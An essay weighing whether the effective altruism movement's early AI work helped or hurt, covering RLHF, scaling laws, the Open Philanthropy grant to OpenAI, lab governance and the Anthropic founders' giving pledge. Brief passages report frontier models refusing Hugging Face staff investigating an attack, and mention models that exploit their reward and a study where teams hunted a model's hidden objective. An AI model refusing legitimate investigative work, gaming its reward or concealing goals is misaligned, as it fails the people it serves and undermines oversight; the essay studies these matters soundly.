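If the villager who warned that a dam might burst had said an earthquake would break it, and cracks then appeared because of poor concrete, she would deserve credit for drawing attention to the dam. But her advice to make it earthquake-proof might have wasted the village's money.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were right in their early writings that AI could become very capable, that its goals could differ from what its makers intended, and that this could happen without malice. But they pictured a machine with a written goal, which is not what companies built. They also expected AI's progress to be sudden, and so far it has not been. That expectation was important to their argument because it was the reason to think that people would get no useful warning and that the first serious mistake would be the last.

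Karnofsky's stated reasons in 2016 have held up better, mainly because he claimed less. In 2012 he had already called a sudden jump unlikely, and he didn't claim catastrophe was the default outcome. His 2016 case needed only a modest chance of transformative AI within 20 years and some technical problems that researchers could describe at the time. One of those problems has since appeared in real systems. The funder's reasons for paying attention to AI therefore look sound, but the most confident arguments of the people who inspired it are either untested or partly wrong.

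The difference also affects which early research was worth funding. Research on what happens inside neural networks, or on systems that exploit their reward, applies to the models companies now sell, while research on specifying a safe goal for a perfectly rational machine was about a system nobody has built.

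## Whether acting early helped or did harm

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, who came to effective altruism in about 2013, suspects that the movement was right about the danger of AI but made it worse. henryaj compares this to virologists who were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, but whose experiments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. People who feared AI took senior jobs at AI companies, where they helped develop scaling laws and training from human feedback, and pressed for larger models. If this brought dangerous systems closer without making them safer, the claim that acting early helped is false, however good the early forecasts were.

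### Human feedback and scaling laws

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a passage plausibly, but it is a poor assistant. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps fix this. The language model writes several answers to a request, and people mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any answer. They then adjust the language model so its answers get higher predicted ratings. People need to judge only a sample of answers because the reward model can rate the rest.

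Christiano worked on this technique to make AI safer. Nobody could write down everything people value, so he wanted to train AI on people's judgments of what it did. But a model that does what its users want is also easier to sell. According to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, a Greek report on Anthropic's prospectus, the company credits its co-founders Tom Brown and Dario Amodei with inventing the technique and calls it central to turning basic language models into assistants such as Claude.

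Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more computing power, data and larger networks. In a simple version, the error $E$ depends on computing power $C$:

$$
E = a\,C^{-b}.
$$

If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same percentage. The gains are small for the money, but a company can predict them. It can train a few small models, work out $a$ and $b$, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying for it. The formula doesn't show which new abilities the larger model will have. Even so, henryaj thinks that without the formula nobody would have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

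The third part of the charge concerns Amodei's time at OpenAI. henryaj, citing the journalist Karen Hao, writes that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up models more gradually. Amodei got his way, and the result was GPT-3.

Amodei took up the movement's ideas early. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish article, reports that in 2010, as a student, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. But his membership doesn't show that the movement caused him to push for larger models. He was an AI researcher who believed they were the fastest way to general intelligence, and he might have pushed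 for them just as hard without ever meeting an effective altruist.

### Would others have found the same methods?

Even henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway, and Christiano thinks much of it would have. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his work on human feedback between 2017 and 2020. His main argument was that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can study harder problems. They learn how training from human judgments fails by trying it, and many of the more ambitious safety proposals use the same components.

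He also thought his work had sped up AI very little. In a note he added later, he made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He put his contribution at a few tenths of a percent, and thought it had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four and a half days.

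A critic who commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was far larger. The critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that human feedback was mostly responsible. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, but he thought it would bring powerful AI only a week or two closer. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic replied that this money was aimed at general intelligence more directly than most AI spending, and that there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

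They also disagreed about whether human feedback made ChatGPT popular. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it much easier to try, and that many people had not noticed how good language models had become. He saw only modest differences between an earlier OpenAI model that learned from examples of good answers and its successor, which learned with a reward model. That comparison is the closest thing to an experiment, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so erratically that it seemed unsellable. This evidence is weak too, because it relies on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without a reward model.

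Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone else who would have done the work. In another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". The critic answered that safety was one of Schulman's motives, and that the only other lab with a similar system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano himself says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Their doubts gave him a good reason to try it, but they also suggest that nobody else was about to.

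His group probably sped up the arrival of the method more than the arrival of powerful AI. Other labs would have had a strong reason to try the method once GPT-3 showed what language models could do, and they could have used cruder methods in the meantime. Some of the most important inventions also came from people who were not working on safety. Christiano notes that language researchers at Google invented the Transformer, and that Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced the approach of first training it on large amounts of text.

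Losing even a few weeks matters if the danger is as great as Christiano's circle believes. Suppose that ten years of preparation would cut the risk of everyone's death from 10% to 5%. Each week of preparation then lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, and losing four weeks raises it by about 0.04 points, or some 3 million deaths in expectation. If research on human feedback brought powerful AI four weeks closer, it did more good than harm only if it also lowered the risk by more than 0.04 points. If it brought powerful AI a year closer, it had to lower the risk by more than half a point. Christiano thinks that losing time did little harm in those years, because so few people were working to reduce the risk.

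People on both sides tend to apply the "it would have happened anyway" argument selectively. The movement's defenders can argue that it did little harm by inventing human-feedback training because others would soon have done so, but then it also deserves little credit for the safety lessons. Some critics say that companies would have done safety research anyway for commercial reasons, yet blame the movement for techniques that companies had even stronger commercial reasons to invent.

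Historians may eventually learn from emails and interviews when other labs began similar work, who argued for larger models and who was ready to pay for them. But they cannot learn from any document how Google would have behaved if ChatGPT had failed, or if OpenAI had never existed. The estimates of a few days and a few weeks leave out most of that uncertainty, including the possibilities in which acting early did the most harm.

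### The OpenAI grant

The movement's most direct contribution to a frontier lab was Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy said in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, not from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

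Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also hoped safety research would gain legitimacy from being done at a leading lab. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support. It knew that OpenAI was then working mostly on making AI more capable.

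The people who made this decision were poorly placed to judge it impartially. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers. It also disclosed that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to publish these ties, but doing so did not make the advice independent.

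When Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was new, Hoffman objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the funder had made its largest grant ever in order to buy a board seat. He thought OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups that worked on the problem directly. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant to Yudkowsky's institute later that year of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got. Hoffman also suspected that long-term safety groups would find it harder to raise money. That prediction failed, since funding for the field as a whole grew enormously. More recent critics in the movement mainly object that a charity should never have paid for research into more capable AI.

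The money probably did little to speed up OpenAI's progress, since the lab had other large sources of funds. Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have mattered more, because it suggested to graduates worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work. The benefits are harder to find. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced concrete changes in what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk. Outsiders can't answer the first question without knowing what the board would have done without Karnofsky. One discouraging sign is that Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic soon after the three-year partnership ended. People close to the funder evidently did not think the partnership had made OpenAI cautious enough.

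### Cautious people inside the labs

Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant is also the usual defense of people who went to work at frontier labs. The argument is that somebody will build powerful AI, and it is better if the builders include people who worry about it.

Many people in AI safety are not convinced that acting early helped. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of the field's experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of them thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, remarked that if people alarmed by climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Another, Adam Gleave, said that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". But Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because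 ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got policymakers interested. The interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic, so the other 12 did not necessarily disagree with the five. The interviewees already took the danger seriously and had no obvious reason to belittle their own field.

A cautious lab can also delay its own product without slowing its rivals. Anthropic was testing Claude privately before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

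Anthropic has tried to protect its caution from commercial pressure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a trust, meant to have five independent trustees, that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. But Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, found that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's caution therefore still depends mostly on its founders, who have said they will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

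Cautious staff have clearly made their companies more open. Outsiders know that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence because Hubinger, who works there, said so. Anthropic's promise to admit independent examiners also came from a chief executive who had worried about AI for years. These benefits are real, but helping outsiders see a dangerous race more clearly does not necessarily slow it.

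### What the safety work achieved

Matthews listed the careers of people he had met in 2015 as proof of the movement's influence. One skeptic who responded to his retraction doubted that effective altruists had done much to make AI safer. The skeptic could not name a breakthrough in alignment from Yudkowsky's institute, which had existed for 25 years, or from Redwood, which had existed for five. Any company that wants to sell a reliable product would have done much of the same work.

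Interpretability is the easiest case for the skeptic, because companies would surely have studied the inside of their models eventually. Customers don't want to rely on a system that nobody understands. But Olah began before there was much of a product to explain, and a field that starts several years early has more methods ready when companies need them.

There is some evidence that the methods can help. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Because the successful teams could search the training data, their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The skeptic compared the result to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is much easier than curing a patient. The experiment shows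 that such tools may one day reduce risk, but not that they have already done so.

Commercial motives explain independent evaluators much less well, because a company has good reasons to test its own models but far less reason to pay outsiders who may publish embarrassing results. METR told Transformer (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*) that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it needs other donors. Without the movement, governments or universities might have filled the gap, though probably later. METR has corrected Anthropic's account of its own progress, and with Redwood it found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company could then repair. Independent evaluation is the best-documented case of the movement's work leading to something that could make AI safer, though its value depends on whether companies act on what evaluators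 find.

The movement also supplied staff to the British and American testing institutes. Without it, governments might well still have set up such institutes after ChatGPT, but they would have had fewer trained people to hire and would probably have started more slowly.

A trained workforce is the hardest of these benefits to judge. In 2016 hardly anyone outside the movement was preparing people to work on AI safety, and many people took lower-paid jobs to do that work. But someone who learns to train and examine language models for safety work can use the same skills to make them more capable, and frontier labs pay very well for those skills. The movement therefore increased the supply of people for both kinds of work, and nobody has counted how many went into each.

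Safety measures can also hinder defenders. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to study the attackers' commands with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an openly available model, on their own computers.

The movement's defenders respond that it is unfair to ask for proof of a prevented catastrophe, because AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause one. This is fair, but it applies equally to the charge of harm. So far people can measure steps toward safety, such as more institutes, evaluators and researchers, and steps toward danger, such as larger models and more investment, but not how much either has changed the risk.

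### The giving that AI displaced

It is easier to estimate what the money could have done elsewhere. If a malaria charity saves a life for every $5,000, the OpenAI grant could have saved 6,000 people, and the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023 could have saved about 67,000. These figures are probably too high, because charities use up their cheapest opportunities first and the funder might have chosen another cause or kept the money. Even so, the AI work would need substantial benefits to justify the spending.

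Some effective altruists reply that money made from AI will repay the other causes. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees also intend to donate. The estimated value of the founders' promise has risen sharply in a year. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth. In March, Transformer put each founder's share at 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. By October each stake was worth $14 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026). An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the promise at $112 billion based on the price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November. The table converts each figure into the value of the promise.

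| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the founders' promise |
|---|---|---:|
| January | $3.7 billion per founder | $21 billion |
| March | 1.8% each of a $380 billion company | $38 billion |
| October | $14 billion per founder | $78 billion |
| November | Price in the share offering | $112 billion |

The last figure, $112 billion, is consistent with the offer price. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven founders total 1.70 billion shares. If 80% of those, or 1.36 billion shares, are worth $112 billion, each is worth about $82, which is close to the offer price. Transformer described the March figure as nearly ten times everything that Coefficient Giving had ever given away, but Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL, so the true ratio was less than five.

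None of this money is certain. Takvim reports that the founders' promise is not legally binding and that they have not yet distributed any of it. By November 24 the shares had fallen below the offer price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Still, backing out would damage the founders' reputations. NDTV quotes Amodei complaining of a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" among rich people who call philanthropy useless.

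It is also unclear how much would go to the causes that lost out. Some will go to AI safety, politics or animals, and one founder plans to donate to a savings program for American children. But replacing the $336 million that global health lost to AI would take only 0.3% of the $112 billion. The prospect of this money may already be helping. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in the future.

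This reply has three weaknesses. Donations in 2027 can't save a child who died of malaria in 2018, although they could save more children in total. The founders' generosity also comes partly from the movement's older interest in poverty, since Amodei promised a tenth of his income years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. And Open Philanthropy did not defend its 2016 decision by predicting that worried researchers would become billionaires and give their money away, so it will have been lucky if they do.

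The larger difficulty is that the money comes from selling frontier AI. Suppose that 1% of the founders' promise, or $1.12 billion, goes to malaria charities and saves 224,000 people. If Anthropic's existence has raised the chance of everyone's death by more than about one in 36,000, it will have caused more deaths in expectation than those donations prevent. If Anthropic has lowered the chance by that much, its effect on AI has done more good than the donations. No current method can detect a change that small in either direction.
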